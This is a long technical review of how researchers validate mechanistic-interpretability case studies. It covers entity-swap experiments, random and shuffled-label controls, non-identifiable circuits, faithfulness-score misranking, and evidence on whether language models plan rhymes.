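Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts, rather than only selected features, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, counting indirect paths, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation strength did. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to prune.

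They then took pairs of features, removed the earlier feature in each pair, applying the change from its own layer to two layers later, and measured how much the later feature's activation changed. Across 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. At 0.72, one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

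The figure is good evidence that the graphs identify which connections matter, but it doesn't reflect the sign or size of effects. Influence scores don't distinguish promoting a feature from suppressing it, and the figure would be the same if every effect were half as large as predicted. For later features inside the patched layers, the method also partly guarantees agreement.

Accuracy falls with distance, as it did in the whole-model perturbation test. The researchers note that this seems at odds with how often their case-study interventions succeeded. The case studies' looser standard probably explains part of the discrepancy. Pushing a group of features hard at its most effective layer can move an answer in the right direction even if the graph is badly wrong about the size of each effect along the path.

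### Swapping entities at scale

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tested supernode labels with 44,596 swap experiments on Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT with about 2.5 million features. The prompts covered four domains and required two-step recall, such as naming the capital of the state containing a city or the founder of the company that makes a product.

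Software grouped the features. For each graph, a language model wrote a few short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then sorted the features by how they responded to the probes and gave them names such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)". Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules on a small set of graphs and froze them before the main experiments.

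To swap one entity for another, the researchers set the original entity's features to minus two times their activation and added the new entity's features at 20 times their own activation. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's short continuation. They let the attention patterns change, so a success was less likely to follow automatically from the setup.

In each domain, researchers can swap three groups of features: the input (such as the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). They can swap these groups in seven combinations and at many strengths, so the reported success rate depends heavily on how they choose the combination and strength.

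| Domain | Pairs | All three groups, fixed strength | Best combination and strength for each pair | Random features, best of three sets | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. state capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

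The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labeled set but came from outside the relevant supernodes. The last column uses the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labeled features. Intervention strength was also searched for both controls.

Labeled features did much better than either control in three domains. For painters, the comparison with influential features covered only 56 pairs and was not statistically significant. The comparisons also slightly favored the labeled features, since there were seven combinations of them to choose from, compared with three random sets and one set of influential features.

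Two of the paper's control figures for state capitals are inconsistent. It reports a success rate of 4.6 percent for individual random sets at the fixed strength, but only 0.7 percent for the best of three sets after the strength search. The best of several attempts can't succeed less often than the average attempt, so the two figures were probably scored differently. Both are far below the rate for labeled features.

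Most of the gain from choosing came from choosing which groups to combine. For state capitals, picking the best combination for each pair raised the rate to 69.8 percent before any strength search, while using the best single combination, state plus capital, for every pair gave 43.6 percent. For books, using book plus author for every pair reached 66.7 percent, so a rule fixed in advance would have kept most of the advantage.

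#### Strength and suppression

Stronger swaps often worked worse. When the default strength of 20 failed, successful swaps clustered around strengths of 2.4 and 6.9. For example, swapping Indiana for Arkansas produced a meaningless fragment at 20 but "Little Rock" at 5. Strengths of 50 to 200 fixed none of 80 near misses and damaged swaps that already worked. In Anthropic's Dallas study, the swaps for places outside the United States used four times the strength of the swaps for states. Without a curve of effect against strength, a reader can't tell how close those stronger swaps were to breaking down in the same way.

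Removing the original answer proved very little. At the fixed strength, intervening on random features removed it from 83 percent of the state-capital continuations, compared with 93 percent for labeled features. In the other three domains, random features removed it more often than labeled ones did. A case study that inhibits a supernode and reports only that the answer changed has therefore shown an effect that arbitrary features often produce too. A change to a specific new answer is much stronger evidence.

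#### A check on human labels

One set of experiments used a hand-labeled Dallas graph. Swapping in the Dallas features from that graph redirected the model to "Austin" from 38 of the 49 other states, compared with 40 using automatic labels. The person labeling the graph had kept only 22 features, and each swap amplified about four of them, compared with about 97 for the automatic method. No swap worked when the labels were shuffled among the same 22 features. Using the 100 most influential features worked for 6 of the 49 states.

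That last control performed much better in an earlier version, where the sets of 21, 100 and 200 most influential features succeeded for 63, 69 and 82 percent of the states, nearly matching the labeled features. Birardi and Paulo noticed that these sets had inherited the automatic labels, which allowed the software to select useful subsets. Without the labels, the rates fell to 6, 12 and 2 percent. The corrected version also had only one combination to try instead of seven, so removing the labels may not explain the whole drop. However, the control with shuffled labels had all seven combinations and never succeeded, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't produce successes.

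These experiments test the labels on supernodes more than the arrows between them. Amplifying features that directly promote "Sacramento" can produce "Sacramento" even if the model doesn't normally reach it through "California". Changing only the city tests the chain better, because the effect has to pass through the state to reach the capital. This succeeded for 8.3 percent of pairs, compared with 24.1 percent when only the state was changed. Overshoot may explain many of those failures, since this comparison used the fixed strength of 20, but the result still doesn't confirm the chain.

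Some failures suggested that labels were too broad. When Birardi and Paulo swapped Vermont for Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a Kansas city that isn't the capital. They conclude that the "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in Kansas in general.

### Why a true mechanism can fail and a false one can pass

A model may have several routes to the same answer. If researchers block one, the others may still produce the answer, and previously inactive components may switch on to compensate. An inhibition test would then show no effect even though the blocked mechanism had been operating. Something similar happened in the "Aunt Sally" experiments, where later attention heads normally took over when some heads stopped attending to the name. Researchers can detect this kind of backup by blocking two suspected routes separately and then together. If the answer survives each block alone but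 not both at once, the routes back each other up.

Large interventions create a different problem. They push activations outside the range that occurred in training, so later layers may respond in ways they never do in normal use. This can hide a true mechanism, as when too much "Arkansas" produced a meaningless fragment. It can also make a false mechanism look real, since a strong enough push in almost any direction disturbs the answer.

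A false mechanism can pass even without a large push. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this possibility in 2023 for subspace patching, in which researchers take the part of a model's activations that lies along one direction and replace it with the same part from another prompt. Suppose a layer's activations contain two numbers:

- $d$ is −1 for Texas and +1 for California, but no later layer reads it.
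- $m$ strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts.

Neither number explains why the model answers differently on the two prompts. Now suppose researchers patch along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two. On the Texas prompt the activations are $(-1, 0)$, and their component along $v$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. On the California prompt they are $(1, 0)$, with a component of $+1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the first component with the second gives

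$$(-1, 0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch raises $m$ from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. The researchers might conclude that $v$ carries the state, although the model never uses $m$ to distinguish states. Patching $d$ and $m$ separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task.

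Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition also counts some sensible explanations as illusions, and they attributed the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The dispute applies only partly to transcoder features. The risk is highest for directions that researchers found by searching for an effect on the output when patched, whereas a transcoder learns its features by reconstructing MLP outputs. But a feature's output may still include a component that the model doesn't normally use, and injecting the feature at eight times its usual strength amplifies that component too. Choosing the group, layer and strength by their effect on the output also reintroduces some of that search.

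### A stronger experiment

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) show in *DifFRACT*, which applied circuit tracing to a text-to-image model, that several safeguards are practical. They report searching about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, and they kept a graph when it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the experiment later worked. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which came from the altered model, and chose from a set of answers fixed in advance. They also compared features chosen from the graph with features chosen by simpler methods, using the same budget. Intervening on the graph's features changed an object's default color more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than intervening on features picked because they were active together.

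Birardi and Paulo, by contrast, chose their definition of a successful swap after manually checking the outputs that a stricter rule had counted as failures. They applied the new rule to every condition, which keeps the comparison between conditions consistent, but the success rates depend on that rule.

For a language model case study, a good validation experiment would include the following:

- Written predictions. Before any intervention, researchers record the expected new answer and the expected change in each supernode, along with the result that would count as a failure.
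- Random and matched controls. Each control set has the same number of features in the same layers, with similar activation and influence, and gets the same number of attempts. If the labels carry no information, a labeled set still beats three random sets a quarter of the time. Beating 19 of them by luck happens only 5 percent of the time.
- A dose curve. Researchers report the effect at several strengths, including plain removal and strengths within the feature's normal range. An effect that appears only at extreme values is weak evidence.
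- One layer rule. They fix the intervention layer in advance, for example as the last layer before the features whose response they want to test, or they report every layer they tried. Features inside the patched range don't count as evidence.
- Quantitative agreement. They compare the predicted and measured size and sign of each effect after the intervention layer, and give the average error alongside any correlation.
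- Failures. They publish every intervention they ran, including those that had no effect or the wrong one.

Most of these add computing time and little human labor. Birardi and Paulo's full set of swaps, with controls, took about 20 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The matched controls are the hardest part for a hand-built study because someone has to decide which features are unrelated. If the control set accidentally includes relevant features, a true mechanism will look weaker than it is.

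## Could a wrong explanation pass the same tests?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, the researchers found that activity in parts of the fish's brain predicted the emotional situations. They had tested each of the scan's thousands of small brain volumes without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

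*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any explanation that describes a learned mechanism must be wrong.

The paper demonstrates this on BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave it random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its internal activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves information about its input words, and a word like "awful"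 indicates negative sentiment.

The proposed remedy is a null control, which is a test run where no true effect should exist. Researchers apply the same method to many randomized versions of the network and count how often a random version does at least as well as the real one. With $B$ random versions, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

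With twenty random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. A trained model can pass this control, though. When the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small trained model, its last layers did clearly better than randomized ones.

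The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption covers reading an attribution graph for ideas, but not publishing a claim that the graph shows how the model produced its answer.

### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

Case studies depend on features that people can name, but models with random weights can also yield features that seem readable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description identified the tokens that activate it. In many settings, random models scored about as well as trained ones, especially at the larger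 sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random embedding.

The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics appear rarely, and a random network preserves much of it. But features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature for the word "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence of learned computation. The "Texas" features in the Dallas study are better evidence because they respond to varied Texas-related contexts.

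In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version, each feature's output direction had to stay close to its random starting value. This version scored about the same as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features can switch one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about the city.

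The directions in this version were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still lets it reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the features could still learn a lot. Fixing the directions completely is a stricter control, and it lowered the causal editing score from about 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but random directions alone achieve most of the score. Without such a baseline, a researcher who reports a successful edit can't tell how much of the success came from learned features.

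Korznikov and colleagues did not run these controls on transcoders and do not claim that the same gaps would appear there. They say the method would work on transcoders too.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

An explanation that beats a random network reflects something the model learned, but it may still be wrong. Several explanations may fit the evidence equally well, which makes the correct one non-identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the field's deeper problem and gives a small example.

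A model receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit that produces the output, and sets any unit outside the proposed circuit to 0.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
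| Circuit with only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the model's normal behavior perfectly. Choosing the simplest one eliminates the complete circuit and leaves no way to decide between the two incomplete ones. Only interventions on both units identify the correct circuit.

The example also shows that an experiment can succeed and still mislead. A researcher who believes that the circuit contains only $A$ sets $A$ to 1 and sees the output change as predicted. This is equivalent to an injection experiment in a case study, and it does not reveal $B$. Inhibition would reveal the problem, since setting $A$ to 0 when $X$ is 1 leaves the output at 1. An injection that works, paired with an inhibition that fails, is a sign of a second route. In this model the researchers knew which interventions would separate the candidates, but they say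 that finding such interventions in a large network is still an open problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then counted the interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

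They also worked in the other direction, starting with two of the 56 possible ways to compute XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for neurons that matched each step. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. This result is more serious for case studies because these explanations had already passed intervention tests.

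As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Some of this growth may come from near-duplicates, since two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately. But the 159 matches include two different algorithms, so near-duplicates can't be the whole explanation.

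It isn't clear what this implies for a language model. A larger network offers more candidate explanations, but a language model also uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on up to four logic gates at once. They acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

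They also consider whether it matters that several explanations pass the same tests. If all of them make the same correct predictions, any of them is good enough for predicting or controlling the model, but not for a safety auditor who wants to know why the model gave an answer.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers usually choose between candidate circuits with a faithfulness score. They run the circuit inside the model, replace the signals from everything outside it, and measure how close the output stays to the original. The score compares only outputs, so it does not measure mechanistic faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score at least identifies the circuit that better reproduces the model's behavior.

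Geng and colleagues ran four automated circuit discovery methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) on fourteen tasks. Four tasks came from earlier circuit studies of pretrained models, including indirect object identification and the completion of a year range. The other ten used small models with known circuits from a benchmark called InterpBench. Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, which produced 4 × 14 × 30 = 1,680 circuits.

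They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size, from the same task and method. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 new prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the year task, they instead checked whether the completed year was later than the starting year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second set of prompts.

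The table gives the results for the four pretrained-model tasks. The replacement signals came either from other prompts or were all set to zero.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked, signals from other prompts | Average loss | Pairs misranked, signals set to zero | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
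| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is the difference in held-out performance between the two circuits, in percentage points, averaged over the misranked pairs.

Misranking is common in these results, but most of the losses are small. The researchers tested each circuit three times on each of the 100 prompts, so on most of these tasks a one-point loss means about three different answers out of 300. Some reversals between circuits this similar would happen by chance. Large errors that didn't depend on the scoring formula were rare. In 144 of the 15,948 comparisons on these tasks (0.9 percent), three different formulas all gave the higher score to a circuit whose held-out performance was at least five points worse.

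Losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by replacing parts of the known circuits with other connections. On the year task, the score misranked 53 percent of pairs when signals were set to zero, with an average loss of 25.5 points. When signals were replaced with those from other prompts, it misranked 4.4 percent, with an average loss of 1.2 points. Setting signals to zero is therefore a much less reliable way to compare circuits on this task.

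Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. In an invented example, the model gives the correct name a probability of 52 percent and the wrong name 48 percent. One circuit gives them 48 and 52 percent, and another gives them 90 and 10. The KL divergence is about 0.003 for the first circuit and 0.47 for the second, so the first scores better even though only the second gives the same answer as the model. The score isn't obviously wrong, because the first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's.

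Geng and colleagues emphasize a different cause, context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it. When researchers replace those signals, the circuit runs in conditions that never occur in the intact model, and it may score well because it copes with these conditions. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits in which the misranking persisted on both sets of prompts and caused a loss of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals at some of the replaced connections, without changing either circuit. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration corrected the ranking on both sets.

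This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. But the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a restored signal may contain information that the circuit could not have computed. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often a restoration turns a right ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues also point out that their held-out test measures behavior, so the circuit that does better on it may not be the model's real mechanism.

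### Do these results carry over to attribution graphs?

The misranking result applies only partly to these case studies. Software calculates an attribution graph with a fixed formula instead of searching for the subgraph with the best faithfulness score. A typical case study intervention also changes only a few features and leaves most of the model's activity in place, so it distorts the context less than cutting out a whole circuit does.

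Context distortion would matter more if researchers tested whether the boxes in a published diagram can produce the answer by themselves. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers built circuits for subject-verb agreement from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. Circuits of about 100 features accounted for most of the model's behavior on the task, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted reached a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model. Removing the error nodes also severely disrupted the model. The score could be low because the explanation leaves out most of the mechanism, or because removing so much of the model's activity disrupted the parts that remained.

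Researchers also reintroduce selection when they try several groupings of features and keep the one with the strongest intervention effect, because they are then using that effect as a faithfulness score. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan delivery routes, shows that such a score may not distinguish between explanations. Three methods for rating input importance were almost equally good at finding the input whose disturbance changes the network's decision, but they disagreed about which kind of input mattered most. Disturbing the top-rated input changed 47 percent of decisions in one trained network and 27 percent in a control that used the same network with random weights. The trained network passes the test, but more than half of the apparent effect is present without training.

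Non-identifiability applies more directly to single-prompt case studies. In the two-step Boolean model of Lange and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder fitted the model perfectly but gave different circuits. A graph is unique only for a given transcoder, and researchers must also choose how to label and group its nodes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence. For a case study, this could mean publishing the graphs from both kinds of transcoder, along with any rival grouping that passed the same intervention tests.

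Researchers have run some of the relevant null controls on graphs or on closely related methods:

| Control | What it tests | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the language model | Whether the method finds nameable features without any learning | Heap and colleagues found similar scores with sparse autoencoders, but simpler features |
| Random directions in the feature dictionary | Whether successful edits need learned features | Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller but still substantial editing score |
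| Random features in a swap | Whether arbitrary features can produce the predicted answer | Birardi and Paulo found success rates of 0 to 7.6 percent on Gemma-2-2B |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the labels contain the information that makes a swap work | Birardi and Paulo found no successes on one hand-labeled graph |
| Blinded annotators | Whether people find a convincing story in a meaningless graph | Mazur and colleagues blinded the people who judged output images, which tests the effect of an edit but not the reading of a graph |

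Blinding matters most where people do the interpreting. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the attribution graph. They know the prompt and the answer, so they know what a sensible explanation should contain. Anthropic's researchers mislabeled features even when studying addition, where they could check every case.

Random weights are a less useful control for a complete case study because a model with random weights would not answer "Austin", so there would be no behavior to explain. Scrambling the graph of a trained model is a better control because it keeps the prompt, the answer and the transcoder while removing only the meaning of the features.

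### What is hard to get by chance

The best defense of case studies is that their predictions are specific. Suppose each of the five Dallas swaps had a 7.6 percent chance of succeeding by luck, the highest rate that Birardi and Paulo found for random features. If the swaps were independent, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 2.5 in a million. The real figure is uncertain because the rate comes from another model and researchers may not publish every swap they try, but luck is still an implausible explanation.

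*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also tests specific predictions. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), it counts a rhyming word as planned only if the model's features both predict the word before the model writes it and have a causal effect on it. A wrong explanation is much less likely to meet both conditions than to meet one.

But an explanation can pass a comparison with random features and still be wrong. The "California" features may represent the state, or they may only promote "Sacramento" and other Californian words. Both explanations predict that the swap will work, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would call this a mismatch between the quantity measured, which is what the features can cause, and the claim, which is about what the model does with them.

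Two controls would test the defense. One measures how often people accept a false story. Researchers would give annotators a mix of real graphs and graphs whose feature descriptions have been randomly shuffled within each layer, without telling them which are which. For each graph, the annotators would either reject it or write an explanation and predict the result of a swap. The researchers would then run every predicted swap. The share of scrambled graphs that yield a satisfying story, and the share of those stories that pass the swap test, would estimate the unknown rates that determine what share of published case studies are false. Scrambled labels are probably easier to reject than a subtle mistake, so the control would give a lower limit on how often false stories pass.

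The other control tests the favored explanation against its closest rival. Researchers could inject the same "California" features into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent the state, the model should answer "Los Angeles". If they mainly promote the capital's name, it should still lean toward "Sacramento".

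## Does a mechanism found on one prompt hold on others?

On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from the city to the state and from the state to its capital. Suppose researchers now trace the same question about Miami. Three things might carry over:

- The same features. The "capital" features that mattered on the Dallas prompt are active again and matter again.
- The same steps. The graph again runs from city to state to capital, although the features for Miami and Florida are new.
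- The same effect. Suppressing the state features, or swapping in another state's, changes the answer as it did on the Dallas prompt.

A new prompt can share some of a mechanism's features, steps and intervention effects without sharing all of them. A feature can be active on the new prompt without influencing the answer, and an intervention that works on one prompt can fail on another even if their graphs have matching boxes. People who cite a case study usually care about the steps and the effects. For example, "the model works out the state first" would still be true of the Miami prompt if every feature in its graph were different.

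### Why single features rarely carry over

Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the CLT grew. This is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a broad feature is inactive on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for U.S. cities may be active for every city except New York and Los Angeles, so it would be missing on a New York prompt even if the model's steps were the same.

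Counting shared features therefore understates how much two prompts have in common. Researchers usually address this by grouping features into supernodes, so that two different "say 'during'" features can be given the same label. But by choosing which features belong together, the researcher also partly decides whether two graphs match.

Splitting a concept across several features also affects interventions. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, changed one fact at a time in Gemma-2-2B, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, and looked for features whose role in the graph changed. A single feature rarely moved the answer, because several features shared each concept. Their software can pool a feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, but they did not evaluate that tool. In *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, swapping entities in two capital-city circuits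 suggested that early and late layers differ in what generalizes.

One study in Lindsey and colleagues' paper allows a comparison of all three levels. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The supernodes they labeled as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so a feature was often active in a language without being among the most influential there. The steps were still the same in each language, with features for "opposite" and for smallness leading to "large" and separate features tracking the language of the answer.

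The effects also carried over across languages. The researchers took "synonym" features from an English prompt and put them in place of the "antonym" features on all three prompts. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. They injected the features at six times their original activation, far outside the normal range, but the answer switched at about four times in all three languages. This is good evidence for shared steps, though it comes from one question about one word.

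### How Haiku plans a rhyme

The poem study makes a more surprising claim, and several groups have since tested it on other models. A model can write a rhyming line by improvising, which means writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by planning, which means choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads to it.

In the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features on the word "it" that represent its rhyme sound activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features on the line break, which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Swapping in "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break.

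Planning involves choosing a word early and then building the line toward it. To test the second part, the researchers traced how the model produced "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features on the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also let the model rewrite the entire line after each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and it restructured the sentence to reach the new ending.

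The evidence above comes from one couplet, but the researchers also tested 25 randomly chosen poems. They injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In a poem that begins with a silver moon, for example, injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow's "verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70 percent figure may include near matches.

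The 70 percent figure measures how often Haiku can use a planned word that researchers supply, not how often it plans by itself. A closer measure of the latter is that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. If the CLT lacked the features, half would be an underestimate of how often Haiku plans; if the model didn't plan, half would be about right. The experiments on 25 poems can't determine which explanation is correct.

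### Planning in other models

Researchers who test for planning on other prompts need a definition that doesn't depend on one poem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires a model's internal representation of a later word to have two effects. It must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning). A model that completes "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but that representation probably doesn't cause it to write the next word, "is", so this would not count as backward planning.

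The study used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and began with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" instead of "a" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

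In the graphs, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an". The researchers then wrote a rule to find such planning features on every prompt. It selected features that were active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of their ten top text examples. Setting these features to zero reduced the probability of the correct article on "an" prompts but had almost no effect on "a" prompts. On "an" prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five improved performance sharply, while multiplying random features did not help.

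Prompts that call for "a" and prompts that call for "an" had about the same number of planning features, but the features changed the answer only on the "an" prompts. "A" is the more common article, so a model can produce it by default and needs a plan only to produce "an". A case study of the accountant prompt would therefore be right about "an" prompts and wrong about many "a" prompts, even though the same kind of feature is active on both.

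For rhymes, the study used 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The larger models completed more than half of them with a rhyme. Their graphs contained features that track when a line is about to end and what it has to rhyme with, but even the largest models seldom planned far ahead and did not write toward a chosen word. Steering the models toward particular words in ordinary prose did produce some planning, which increased with model size.

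Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied causal criteria for planning to Gemma-2-2B. Gemma improvised on the poem task where Haiku plans. On a benchmark of short programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in others, and it could switch between similar problems or even from one token to the next. A single graph from this model could therefore support a conclusion of either planning or improvisation, depending on which token the researchers traced.

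*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct test of the line-break result, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public CLTs in seven combinations. In six combinations, swapping rhyme features had its largest effect at the last token before the rhyming word, and in the seventh, one token earlier. The injected word reached a substantial probability in only two combinations (48 and 85 percent) and stayed below 1 percent in the other five. Random features also had their strongest effect at the last token, though a much weaker one, because that position has the shortest route to the output. A sharp peak at one position is therefore weak evidence by itself. Haiku's peak is harder to explain this way, since it was several words before the rhyme.

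Jacopin then looked for a plan at the line break in three ways.

| Change at the line break | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap rhyme features, then measure the probability of the injected word just before the rhyme is due | 444 combinations of prompt and new rhyme | No effect beyond noise |
| Swap rhyme features, then let the model write the whole line | 36 runs, 8,640 lines in four conditions | The injected word usually became the first word of the line, and the rhyme did not change |
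| Replace all activations with those from a poem that calls for a different rhyme | 1,260 lines | The rhyme changed in 11 lines, against 4 without the replacement |

Jacopin acknowledges that his first two tests would have missed a plan that used features he hadn't selected. He found his features by looking for ones that promote rhyming words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completion. The third test doesn't have this problem, because it uses no transcoder and replaces everything the model holds at the line break. It is strong evidence that these small models don't keep the rhyme there. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since his models are much smaller than Haiku.

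Other studies suggest that the line break matters more in some larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations, on 1,200 synthetic couplets. If a model plans at the line break, a probe there should clearly outperform probes at later positions. In Google's Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter one. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" in Gemma2 9B. The feature was active on the line break after a couplet's first line, where the model could plan a rhyme, but not after the second, where it had no rhyme to plan. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size, was not active on the line break.

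Predicting a model's future tokens with a probe isn't enough to show that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning even though a probe could predict many of its future tokens. A model may also carry information it never uses. The probe results are consistent with planning in larger models, but the evidence that a model acts on a plan for its rhyme comes mainly from Haiku.

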